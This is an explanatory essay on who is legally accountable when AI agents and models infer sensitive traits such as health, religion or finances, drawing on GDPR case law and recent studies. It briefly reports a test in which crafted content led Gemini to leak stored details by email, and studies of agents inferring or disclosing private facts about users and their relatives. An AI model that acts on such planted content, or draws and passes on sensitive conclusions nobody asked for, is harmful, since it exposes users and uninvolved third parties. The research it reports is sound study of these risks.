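# Legal accountability for sensitive conclusions that AI agents infer

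## What an inference is and how an AI agent makes one

An inference about a person is a conclusion that someone draws from other data, rather than a fact the person supplied or a record states. Companies and their software infer people's health, sexuality, religion, politics and finances, often from ordinary data such as shopping lists. When the conclusion is sensitive, the legal questions are who is accountable for it and whether the consent of the person it concerns could have covered it. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have relevant laws, but courts and regulators have hardly begun to apply them to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools, stored data and memory.

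The best-known example predates such agents. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, describes how the American retailer Target predicted pregnancy from shopping. Target gave each shopper it could identify a code and linked her purchases to it. Its statistician, Andrew Pole, began with women on the store's baby registry, because they had disclosed their due dates, and looked at how their buying changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc sometime in the first 20 weeks. Purchases of scent-free soap and extra-large bags of cotton balls suggested that the birth was close. Pole used about 25 products to compute a pregnancy score and an estimated due date for each shopper. He then ran the model on every regular female shopper in Target's national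 database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

That much is well supported. Pole described the work on stage at a conference in 2010 and later explained it to Duhigg. The conference's chair, Eric Siegel, later published his own account of the affair. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but declined to say which.

The best-known part of the story is an anecdote, with much thinner support than the prediction itself. A man reportedly walked into a Target near Minneapolis to complain that his daughter, still at school, was getting coupons for cribs and baby clothes. A few days later he apologised, because she was pregnant. Duhigg got this story from one unnamed employee. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reprints Siegel's objection that nothing ties the mailing to Pole's model. Siegel adds that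 Target hid its baby advertisements among unrelated ones, such as a lawn mower next to diapers, so a father would have had little to notice. Duhigg does not say when Target began doing this, which weakens the second objection, because an early mailing may have gone out without the unrelated advertisements. Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky also quotes, thought Target mixed the advertisements because it knew that many of the women on its list were not pregnant.

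### Provided, observed and inferred data

The Article 29 Working Party, a joint advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, sorted personal data by origin in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016). Provided data are what a person knowingly hands over, such as an age typed into a form. Observed data come from the use of a service or device, such as a search history, a location trail or the heartbeat that a wearable records. Inferred data are what a company creates by analysing the other two kinds. The Working Party's examples are a credit score and the outcome of a health assessment. In Target's case, the due date on the registry was provided, the purchases were observed and the pregnancy score was inferred.

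EU law gives people a right to carry their data from one company to another, but the Working Party held that this right covers only provided and observed data, not inferred data. A separate right of access also covers inferences. Under those rules, a shopper could ask to see her pregnancy score but could not insist on taking it to a rival shop. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (2020), kept the same division for online advertising in *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users*.

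An AI agent can retrieve a conclusion that someone else has reached, or it can infer one itself. Suppose a woman asks an agent to sort her paperwork, and it opens a clinic letter containing a diagnosis of diabetes. The agent has retrieved a doctor's conclusion. The letter shows who made the diagnosis and when, and someone can correct it if it is wrong. If there were no letter, the agent might still infer that she has diabetes from orders for glucose test strips, an appointment every three months and some searches for low-sugar recipes. No doctor would have made that diagnosis, and it could be false even if all the records were accurate, because the strips might be for her father. In that case the agent would be wrong about its user and would have come close to inferring the diabetes of her father, who has never used it.

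### How an agent reaches a conclusion nobody asked for

Pole built his model because somebody at Target wanted to know which customers were pregnant. An agent can reach the same kind of conclusion while working on a different task. In January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents, which it describes as early thinking, not guidance. The report lists four capabilities: taking in many kinds of input, planning, acting through tools, and using memory to learn. One of its examples is a shopping agent that checks a customer's bank account to see whether a large purchase fits the month's budget.

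The agent has to read the account statement to answer that question. It needs roughly one figure, but the statement also shows a missed rent payment, a payday loan and a monthly transfer to a clinic. Agents normally read more than the task requires because they often cannot tell what matters until they have looked.

The agent then combines information from different sources. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In one session, a user asks the agent to note the date of an appointment. In another, she mentions the code she used to book it. Later, she comes across a public directory entry explaining that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions establish that she is attending counselling at that clinic on that date, though no single session does.

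The model then reasons from what it has gathered. In the counselling example, the reasoning is close to deduction. Often the model infers only what is likely, as Pole did at Target. Pole had to learn the pattern from a registry of women with known due dates, but a language model can draw on associations from its training text. The agent may not need the conclusion for its task. But if the user asks for a packing list for her next appointment, knowing whether it is for counselling seems to help.

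Yang and colleagues measured how often such a conclusion reaches the answer. They wrote 288 synthetic histories in which the sessions reveal something sensitive only when combined. They ran these through six memory systems and then set an ordinary task that did not call for the sensitive fact. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answers and was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. A case counted as a disclosure only if at least two of three answers each stated the person, the service, the place and the date.

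| What the model received | Cases with full disclosure |
|---|---|
| No history | 0% |
| Items retrieved by a memory system | 5.9% to 13.9%, depending on the system |
| The complete history | 22.9% |

The users are invented and the model is far from the strongest available, so these rates do not apply to leading commercial agents. The rates also exclude conclusions the model drew but did not write down. The more durable finding is that inspecting each record on arrival would not prevent these inferences. A filter would pass the date, the code and the directory entry, because each is harmless when the agent stores it.

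An agent with memory may also keep what it has worked out. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using made-up users who mentioned personal details in conversation. The agents stored a wide range of these details, including some about health. On average, the memory that users could inspect showed about 20% fewer attributes than the agents held, and all five agents still revealed some details after the user had deleted everything. The audit covers provided data, because the made-up users stated these details themselves. An agent's own conclusions are probably no easier to find or delete, and a user is less likely to look for something she never said.

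Storing an inference also makes it harder to distinguish from a retrieved fact. Once the memory contains the entry "has diabetes", a later session can look it up as though it came from the clinic, without seeing that the agent inferred it from test strips. Companies and experts that the ICO consulted expected wrong information in an agent's memory to affect many later decisions.

Finally, the agent may act on the conclusion or pass it on. In a proof of concept by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini disclosed stored details to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%. That test used content crafted to provoke a leak, so it shows that such a leak is possible but is weak evidence about everyday use. An agent can also reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's actions can leak information even when it transmits no sensitive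 data. For example, if the shopping agent concludes that its user is short of money and asks three lenders for quotes, the lenders can infer the same thing. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether an assistant's routine messages to other people contain cues from which the recipients could infer sensitive traits.

All of this can happen even when no company is seeking the sensitive information. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the same report, warns that an agent may infer sensitive data and use them in a decision even when such data have nothing to do with the purpose of the processing.

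### Two legal models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK keeps its own version. The GDPR covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (the "data subject"). Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Consent is one; others include the performance of a contract and the "legitimate interests" of a business, where the person's own interests do not outweigh these.

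For some data the GDPR goes further and starts from a ban. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining special category data*, sets out the list in Article 9:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data
- biometric data, when someone processes them to identify a person uniquely
- health
- sex life or sexual orientation

Processing these special category data requires one of ten exceptions as well as the ordinary legal ground. Some exceptions were written for hospitals, employers and public bodies, but Rijo argues that a shop or an advertiser can realistically use only explicit consent. The list of special categories is closed and does not include financial data. An inference that someone has little money is still personal data and still needs a legal ground, but it does not in itself trigger the ban on processing special category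 data, even if a landlord could use it against that person.

American privacy law mostly works by notice and choice. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) explains that a company publishes a notice of what data it collects and how it uses the data, and people decide whether to accept. Sometimes they have to opt in, and sometimes the company may proceed until they opt out. Many laws add stricter rules for sensitive data, though what counts as sensitive varies from state to state. The GDPR has five legal grounds besides consent, so Solove's description of it as an opt-in law is too simple.

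His main objection is that inference defeats this arrangement. Target's customers thought they were telling the shop about soap and lotion, and a notice about purchase records would not have told them otherwise. Special rules for sensitive data also don't help much if anyone can derive that data from ordinary data. The objection applies to both systems, but it is stronger against the American one, to the extent that the American system relies on a choice made when the company collects the data. Under the GDPR, drawing the conclusion is itself processing and needs its own justification, whatever the notice mentioned. It will often also be profiling, the GDPR's term for automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

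The GDPR places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A retailer that chooses to score its customers on how likely they are to be pregnant is a controller. Two organisations can be joint controllers. In an example from the Board's guidelines, a shoe company asks a social network to show an advertisement to single men aged 30 to 45. Both are controllers for that targeting, even if the shoe company never sees any profiles. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud firm does when it stores the retailer's purchase records and runs the scoring on the retailer's instructions.

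Purpose limitation bars a controller from collecting data for one stated purpose and then using them for an incompatible one. An online shop that takes a home address for a delivery and later wants to add it to an advertising profile must show that the law allows this new purpose. Explicit consent is agreement that a person expressly states, for a specific use that she has been told about. A pharmacy would have explicit consent if a customer signed a separate statement allowing it to use her prescriptions to recommend supplements, but not if she had only accepted the general terms of its app.

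An inferred trait raises the same three questions whether a statistician, an advertising network or an AI agent produced it. Is the conclusion protected, or only the data behind it? Who is responsible for the conclusion when one company built the system, another deployed it and a third received the result? What would the person have had to consent to, if nobody knew beforehand what the conclusion would be?

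## What models infer from phone data: the PRIVA-SEE experiment

How much these questions matter depends partly on what a model can infer and how often it is right. Researchers have been measuring this since at least 2013, when *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel) described a model that predicted personal traits from people's Facebook Likes. The model correctly distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from Caucasian Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. Some of the Likes that helped predict a trait had no obvious connection with it. The University of Cambridge, where two of the researchers worked, gave the example of liking curly fries, which was associated with high IQ.

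Income was harder to predict. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of at most 0.43 between predicted and actual income. Likes and status updates therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in income.

Like Pole at Target, these researchers had to train their models on people whose traits they already knew. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that language models could infer personal traits without this training. They gave nine off-the-shelf models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. In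 one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre. After software removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 still identified location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

An answer counted as "right" here if it matched the label the researchers had assigned after reading the profile, sometimes with the help of a search engine. The Reddit users never confirmed these labels. The researchers scored only the attributes they were at least quite certain of, so the test left out cases where the comments revealed little and a model might have guessed badly. None of the eight attributes is on the GDPR's list of special categories.

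### The smartphone study

In September 2026, Radway, Robert and colleagues went further on both points in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. They looked for sensitive conclusions and asked the people concerned whether those conclusions were true. Their system, PRIVA-SEE, imitates how an advertising company might use language models to profile people from their phones.

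The researchers recruited 465 American adults through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person installed an app and gave it at least partial access to contacts, calendar, location and photos, and on iPhones to reminders. The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos. It chose photos likely to be revealing, preferring screenshots, favourites and folders with names like "private" or "secret".

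The open model Llama 3.3 70B analyzed the contacts, calendar and location, and another open model, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, analyzed the photos. The prompts asked for inferences about sensitive subjects such as politics, relationships and medical diagnoses. A further step selected the draft inferences most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, and each participant received five of them, after less than three minutes on average. Participants rated the accuracy of each inference and reported how comfortable and how surprised they were. They then saw the model's reasoning and rated that too.

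| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

At five inferences each, the total was about 2,300. Of these, 8.5% were about medical conditions, 4.5% about religion, 2.6% about mental health, 2.4% about politics and 1.4% about sexual orientation. All of these subjects fall within the GDPR's special categories. Financial status, which does not, was more common than any of them, at 17.4%. These shares reflect what the researchers told PRIVA-SEE to look for, so they do not show how often an agent would infer an illness during an ordinary task such as booking a train ticket.

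Some of the output involved little or no inference. The system read a policy number from a photo of an insurance card. It concluded that a participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from a calendar entry celebrating two months on Concerta, a drug for the condition. Other conclusions rested on weak evidence but were correct. The system inferred that one participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived nearby, and the participant rated this as accurate. The 48.8% covers all of these, so the figure for inferences in the strict sense is probably lower.

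### Conclusions about other people

About 70% of the inferences concerned the phone's user, 23.9% "the user or someone close to them", 9.6% a family member or relationship, and 2.2% a child. Some inferences fell into more than one category. The system drew conclusions about relatives who had not installed the app or agreed to anything. A calendar entry with a name and the word "ultrasound" led it to infer that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant. A contact listed under "Pediatric Medical Genetics" led it to infer that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition.

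The wording of the system's conclusions also made them more likely to be correct. One participant had a rheumatoid centre among her contacts, and the system concluded that she or someone close to her had a condition related to rheumatoid arthritis. Far more people fit that description than have rheumatoid arthritis themselves.

When participants explained what was wrong with an inference or its reasoning, the most common error was a false assumption about income, at 33.3%. For example, the model might assume that a participant was as wealthy as their neighbourhood. This sample was unusually likely to expose that mistake, because 28.7% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the American population by the researchers' figures. Another 18.7% of the errors were about timing, as when the model treated a participant's past involvement in something as current. In 11.9%,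 the model had the wrong person, as when it attributed a husband's high income to the participant. An advertiser might still find these near misses useful, but a lender who relied on them to decide about the participant would be mistaken.

### What the ratings can show

Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding by Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield that major data brokers, who sell profiles to advertisers, averaged 24.4% accuracy on gender and age brackets. The comparison favors PRIVA-SEE because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about each person, whereas PRIVA-SEE could choose its five most promising guesses on any subject and sometimes word them loosely. The two figures also come from different groups of people.

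The ratings are better evidence than the Reddit labels in one respect, because participants know things about themselves that a stranger reading their comments can only guess. The ratings show that off-the-shelf models can draw true and sensitive conclusions from data that ordinary apps request, but they are a weaker guide to the accuracy of a deployed agent. A participant may not know that she has a condition, or whether her sister-in-law is pregnant. She may not want to admit something, or she may accept a vague statement because it is not exactly false. She also rated only the inferences that PRIVA-SEE showed her, so the ratings do not measure how many illnesses it missed. The 48.8% figure is an average over all subjects, so the accuracy of the health inferences could be higher or lower.

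Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound, because a large company would have more data and better models. The Llama models were old by September 2026, and a current model would probably do better with data from the same phones. But an agent that acted on every conclusion, including those that would never have made the top five, could well be wrong more often than PRIVA-SEE was. Conclusions it kept in memory could also go out of date, which same-day ratings cannot measure.

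Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whom the system had wrongly inferred was wealthy, said "I am so broke" and worried that tax officials or burglars might draw the same conclusion. When accurate inferences made people uncomfortable, they mostly said that the subject was private. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 18 regular ChatGPT users, who judged 215 inferences from their own chat histories. These users were more often curious than distressed. They disliked inferences that misrepresented them, as well as some correct ones that they wanted to keep hidden or thought the system didn't need. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so.

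After the phone study, participants were less willing to let apps access any of the four main kinds of data, and the drop was largest for photos. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, all the participants had known from the start which data they were sharing, and they had just seen what a model could infer from that data.

### Other recent findings

An agent can also infer who someone is. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested agents on the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings released without names. With the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, against 56.0% for an older matching method. In a separate benchmark, agents sometimes linked a record to a person without being asked to. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that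 identified users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours. If an agent can identify the person behind an unnamed record, the company holding that record may be holding personal data, and the GDPR would then apply.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a study of Australian users, inferred people's traits from the advertisements they had seen rather than from anything they had written. A language model identified their party preference correctly 41.6% of the time. This was well above the study's census-based baselines, but the model was still wrong for most people. Income was hard to infer, as it had been from Likes, Reddit comments and phone data. These results give some reason to doubt that any trait can be inferred from any data with useful accuracy.

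A model may also answer when it has almost no information. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), researchers asked models to infer traits from social media accounts, including suspended ones. The models still answered for suspended accounts and were about as accurate on gender and politics as for live ones, which suggests that they may have relied on little more than the user's name or picture. The GPT-based models were worse at inferring age and socioeconomic status for women than for men, and a small Llama model did not identify any conservative's politics correctly.

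### Telling a model not to infer

A developer can instruct a model not to draw sensitive conclusions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) reports that Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model from early 2025 that accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes from users' voices in 27% of test prompts. The rate fell to 0.4% when Microsoft added a system message (a developer's standing instruction to a model) telling it not to infer such attributes.

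The test was narrower than this summary suggests. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft's researchers prepared hundreds of recordings in which a speaker made an irrelevant statement, such as "Fire is hot", and then asked outright for one of 12 attributes, including race, sexual orientation, religion and medical conditions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained an inference. The 27% is the rate at which the model complied with a direct request, and the test did not measure whether its answers were true. With only hundreds of prompts, 0.4% is a handful of answers at most. The result is good evidence that an instruction can stop a model from stating such conclusions when asked, but much weaker evidence that an agent would not silently use them while doing something else.

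Other instructions leave models more room to infer sensitive attributes. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests audio models with a prompt that discourages speculation about such attributes unless they are "crucial for the task", and an agent with a broad task could treat many attributes as crucial. Under the privacy prompt in *InferPriv*, the assistant should share only the details that a recipient needs, but should still use everything relevant in its memory. This limits what goes into the message but leaves the assistant free to draw sensitive conclusions.

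Developers also disagree about which inferences to forbid. OpenAI's rule for its voice model is mainly aimed at unfounded conclusions. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes traits that a recording could not establish, which the model should refuse to infer, from traits that a recording plausibly could, such as an accent. Microsoft's test counted any inference about a listed attribute, such as the speaker's country of origin, as a failure, even if it was well founded.

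Whether a model infers someone's religion can depend on a few sentences written by the company that deploys it. Radway and colleagues asked for sensitive inferences in their prompts, while Microsoft used its system message to prevent them. Anyone who runs an open model like Phi can leave that message out.

### Why many conclusions about rare traits are false

Even an accurate model will produce mostly false conclusions if it looks for something rare. Suppose that 2% of people have a certain condition, and that a test is right for 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, the test would give these results:

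| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Do not have it | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The test flags 1,160 people, of whom 180, or about 16%, have the condition. The other 84% are healthy, and they outnumber the true cases because far more healthy people were tested. A test that declared everyone healthy would be right 98% of the time but would find nobody who has the condition. The 88% in the Facebook study measures how well the model separated gay from straight men. For the same reason, it does not mean that 88% of the men the model labelled gay were gay.

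The starting rate, or base rate, need not be that of the whole population. If an agent has already found a prenatal appointment in a woman's calendar, pregnancy is much more likely. If half the people tested have the trait, the same test would be correct for 90% of those it flagged. An agent that flags people from their shopping alone is therefore likely to be wrong more often than one that has also read a particular person's diary, even if both use the same model.

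A company that acts on the test will treat all 1,160 people in the "flagged" column as ill, and it cannot tell which 180 are. If the law protected people only from true conclusions, the 980 who are not ill would have no protection against being treated as ill. The company would also have to collect more health data to find out whom the law protected. A duty to be accurate would help the 980, who could ask the company to correct the mistake, but not the 180, who are ill and may have wanted nobody to know. They need a rule about whether the company may draw or use the conclusion at all.

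## The proposed right to reasonable inferences

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Wachter and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, proposes such a rule. Companies would have to justify certain inferences before using them, and people would be able to challenge the results.

Their argument starts from two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets the GDPR for national courts. The Court decided both cases under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the two laws define personal data in the same words. In each case, a person wanted to read an assessment that somebody had written about them, and no algorithm was involved.

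### An immigration file and an exam script

The CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014) concerned three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. For each application, a case officer wrote an internal document called a minute to explain the decision. It recorded facts such as the applicant's name, nationality, ethnicity and religion, then applied the law to them in a "legal analysis" that ran from a few sentences to several pages. Until July 2009, the immigration minister released these minutes on request. The minister stopped because the requests created too much work, applicants often misread the analyses, and officials had begun to record their exchanges of views less often. After that, applicants received only a summary of their personal data.

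The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. It considered the analysis to be, at most, information about how the authority had assessed the law and applied it to the applicant's situation. The Court also reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have mistakes corrected. An applicant cannot correct a legal analysis in that way, so access to it would instead serve openness in government, which the directive did not cover. A full and intelligible summary of the facts was therefore enough.

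If an inference is like that legal analysis, a person has no right under data protection law to see or correct it. A shopper could ask a retailer for a list of the lotions she had bought, but not for her pregnancy score.

Three years later, in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU took a wider view of personal data. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times. He asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him, and it sent 17 documents but kept back his exam script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments did so in all three ways because they described Nowak's performance, were meant to evaluate him, and could affect his chance of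 entering the profession.

A pregnancy score meets the same test because it describes the shopper, the retailer computes it to decide how to treat her, and it changes what she receives in the post. After *Nowak*, a company would struggle to deny that such a score is personal data.

The Court did not overrule *YS*, however. The two rulings are consistent if a conclusion about a person is personal data and the reasoning behind it is not. The Advocate General in *YS*, who advised the Court before it ruled, made a similar distinction. As Wachter and Mittelstadt report, she accepted that "obese" can state a fact about someone's weight, but thought that the reasoning behind that description was not a fact about the person. The distinction is not clear-cut, because an examiner's comments often include reasons. On this reading, the user of an AI agent could see the entry "has diabetes" in the agent's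 memory, but might have no right to learn that the agent had inferred it from an order for test strips.

### Whether a person can correct an inference

*Nowak* gives a right to see an assessment but a much weaker right to change it. The Court of Justice held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose of collecting it. An exam is meant to show what a candidate knows, so his wrong answers are an accurate record of his knowledge and he cannot correct them. He could ask for a correction if the institute had mixed up two scripts or lost some pages, or if the comments did not accurately record the examiner's opinion. He might also be able to have the script and comments erased once nobody could challenge the result.

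Wachter and Mittelstadt read *Nowak* to mean that a person can correct the material that goes into an assessment but not the assessment itself, even if it is objectively wrong. That reading goes further than the judgment. An exam has to preserve the candidate's mistakes, but a retailer computes a pregnancy score to find pregnant customers. A high score for a woman who is not pregnant is inaccurate for the retailer's purpose, so the test in *Nowak* seems to support her if she asks for a correction. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that a later ruling could allow such a correction. They think this unlikely when someone has asked for the assessment, as a loan applicant has, but the shopper did not ask for her score.

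Their paper is also not quite consistent on this point. They later call correcting a verifiable inference, such as the belief that someone owns her home, "nothing new" under the GDPR. Predictions and opinions are harder cases. For example, nobody can show today that a borrower will not default in three years.

### Why outputs get less protection than inputs

The larger argument is about who should hear a complaint that an assessment is bad. In both cases the Court treated data protection law mainly as a check on whether an organisation holds the right data and processes them lawfully, so someone who objects to the assessment itself has to use another procedure. That was reasonable for these applicants, because a person refused a permit can go to an administrative court and an exam candidate can appeal to the examining body. It would also be odd for a data protection authority to re-mark accountancy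 papers.

A person assessed by a private company often has no such procedure. Anti-discrimination law sets some limits, but the company is otherwise largely free to judge people as it likes. Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore call inferences "economy class" personal data. The GDPR covers them, but each of its rights is weaker for an inference than for data the person supplied.

The weakness starts with notice. A retailer that collects purchase records from a shopper must tell her what it will use them for, but it cannot tell her about a conclusion it has not yet drawn. If it buys a pregnancy score from another company, it normally has to notify her within a month, but it only has to name the category of data. If it computes the score itself, neither duty applies to the result. Solove makes a similar complaint about American privacy notices, but the gap is narrower in Europe because a retailer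 that already plans to score customers for pregnancy has to disclose that purpose.

The right of access could fill this gap, since she can ask for a copy of her data at any time. But she has to know which company to ask, and the company may withhold some information to protect the rights of others or its own trade secrets.

The shopper can demand that the retailer erase the score if the retailer no longer needs it, if she withdraws her consent and the retailer has no other legal ground, or if she objects successfully. Some legal commentators have argued that the money a company spent on producing an inference should outweigh a request to delete it. Wachter and Mittelstadt reject this, because almost any company could make the same argument about almost any data. If the shopper's request succeeds, the retailer must also tell everyone who received the score, unless that is impossible or would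 take disproportionate effort.

The right to object is stronger than the "economy class" label suggests. If someone objects to being profiled for direct marketing, the company must stop. A European customer of a shop like Target could end the pregnancy scoring by writing to the shop, if she knew about it. For other purposes, a company that relies on its legitimate interests can continue if it shows "compelling legitimate grounds", which the GDPR does not define. A lender would have a better chance of showing these than an advertiser.

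Finally, the GDPR lets a person contest a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Wachter and Mittelstadt think this right achieves little without a standard for judging the decision. For example, if no rule specifies which facts a lender may consider, an applicant cannot show that the lender broke one.

Inferences about health, religion and the other special categories are an exception to this pattern, because a company cannot justify them by its legitimate interests alone. The right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would therefore make the most difference outside Article 9, such as for an inference that someone is short of money. Their paper, first posted in October 2018, five months after the GDPR took effect, predates the rulings in which the Court read Article 9 broadly and dealt with explanations of credit scores.

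### What the right would require

Wachter and Mittelstadt would apply the right only to "high-risk" inferences. They count an inference as high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is very likely to do so in future. They also count it as high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it for an important decision. A decision is important if it has legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a human takes part in it.

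In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Wachter and Mittelstadt had joined the two conditions with "and". If both were required, a retailer could infer pregnancy without having to justify anything, because pregnancy is easy to verify. The 2019 paper leaves the choice open to debate but says that requiring both conditions may set the threshold too high.

Before using a high-risk inference widely, the controller would have to explain:

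1. why the data are an acceptable basis for drawing the inference
2. why the inference is relevant to the purpose or decision, and acceptable for it
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

Acceptability is a moral and social question as well as a technical one. Under its proportionality test, the harm to privacy or reputation from using a source must be in proportion to the expected benefit. The controller would have to disclose whether it relied on proxies, which are ordinary facts that stand in for a sensitive trait, as a postcode can for ethnicity. It would also have to disclose any connection people would not expect, such as one between a person's clicks and her creditworthiness.

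The duty would apply only when the controller deploys the inference "at scale". Wachter and Mittelstadt added this limit so that companies could still experiment, because a method has to be tried before anyone can show that it is reliable.

Once the controller has drawn the inference, the person could challenge it as inaccurate, irrelevant or unreliable, using the controller's published justification as evidence, and could add information. If she showed that a verifiable inference was false, Wachter and Mittelstadt expect that the controller would correct it. If the inference was a prediction or an opinion, she could try to persuade the controller, but it would not have to change the inference.

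A data subject would have no right to change the model. In *Nowak* the exam questions were not the candidate's personal data, even though the institute had used them to assess him, and Wachter and Mittelstadt treat a statistical model the same way. They compare a model to the metric system. A patient has rights over her recorded height of 166 centimetres, but not over the centimetre as a unit of measurement.

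### A lender and a phone battery

Suppose a lender's app records how often an applicant's phone runs out of charge. The lender has found that people whose phones often run out are more likely to default, and it uses this pattern to score new applicants. The score is a high-risk inference because it predicts something that nobody can verify when the score is made and helps decide whether the applicant gets a loan.

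The lender would have trouble showing that the data are an acceptable basis for its inference. Few borrowers would expect a bank to care about their battery, and those who found out might start carrying a charger to look reliable. A flat battery may also mean that the phone is old, or that its owner works long shifts away from a socket or has no settled home. In that case the lender is penalising her for being poor while treating the flat battery as a sign of carelessness. The lender could reply that battery records are less intrusive than bank statements, and that they might help someone with no credit history to get a loan.

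Relevance is easier to show. The risk of default clearly matters to a decision about a loan. It would matter much less to an employer that bought the score from the lender, and the employer would need its own justification. The right would apply equally to inferences that a company receives from others.

For reliability, suppose that the lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers:

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
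|---|---|---|---|
| Phone often flat | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |
| Phone rarely flat | 340 | 7,660 | 8,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

In the first group 8% defaulted, compared with about 4% in the second. With this many borrowers, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The inference's reliability depends on how the lender words it. The data support saying that an applicant belongs to a group with an 8% risk, but not that the applicant will probably default, which would have been false for 1,840 of the 2,000 borrowers in the first group. If the lender refused everyone in that group, it would avoid 160 defaults but turn away the 1,840 people who would have repaid.

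The proposal does not specify how reliable an inference has to be. In their blog summary, Wachter and Mittelstadt called for minimum thresholds for testing before and after deployment, but did not suggest any.

A rejected applicant could then explain that her phone is six years old and its battery is worn out. The lender would have to hear her objection, but it could still refuse the loan. If the lender had recorded somebody else's phone by mistake, she would not need the new right. She could already have the record corrected, because the mistake resembles the mixed-up exam scripts in *Nowak*.

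### Objections

The battery example shows that much depends on who decides what is reasonable. A lender may consider a data source acceptable when most of its customers would not. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that controllers should not assess proportionality on their own. They suggest including this assessment in the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for some processing, if these had enough outside review, and they expect standards to vary by sector. Regulators already weigh companies' interests against individuals' under the GDPR, so this kind of judgement would not be new to them. But Wachter and Mittelstadt do not say who would settle a dispute over an inference that nobody can verify. The person would complain to the controller, which could reject the complaint. Unless a regulator or court could review that decision, the right would give the person little more than a chance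 to discuss the inference with the controller.

Trade secrets are a more concrete obstacle. EU law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt think this protection could cover customer profiles and the inferences in them, as well as the software. While the EU was drafting its trade secrets directive, its data protection supervisor asked for an article guaranteeing people access to their data. Legislators moved the point to a recital, which explains a law but is not binding in the same way as an article. The directive still requires companies to follow data protection law, but it does not specify whether trade secrecy or data protection prevails when the two conflict.

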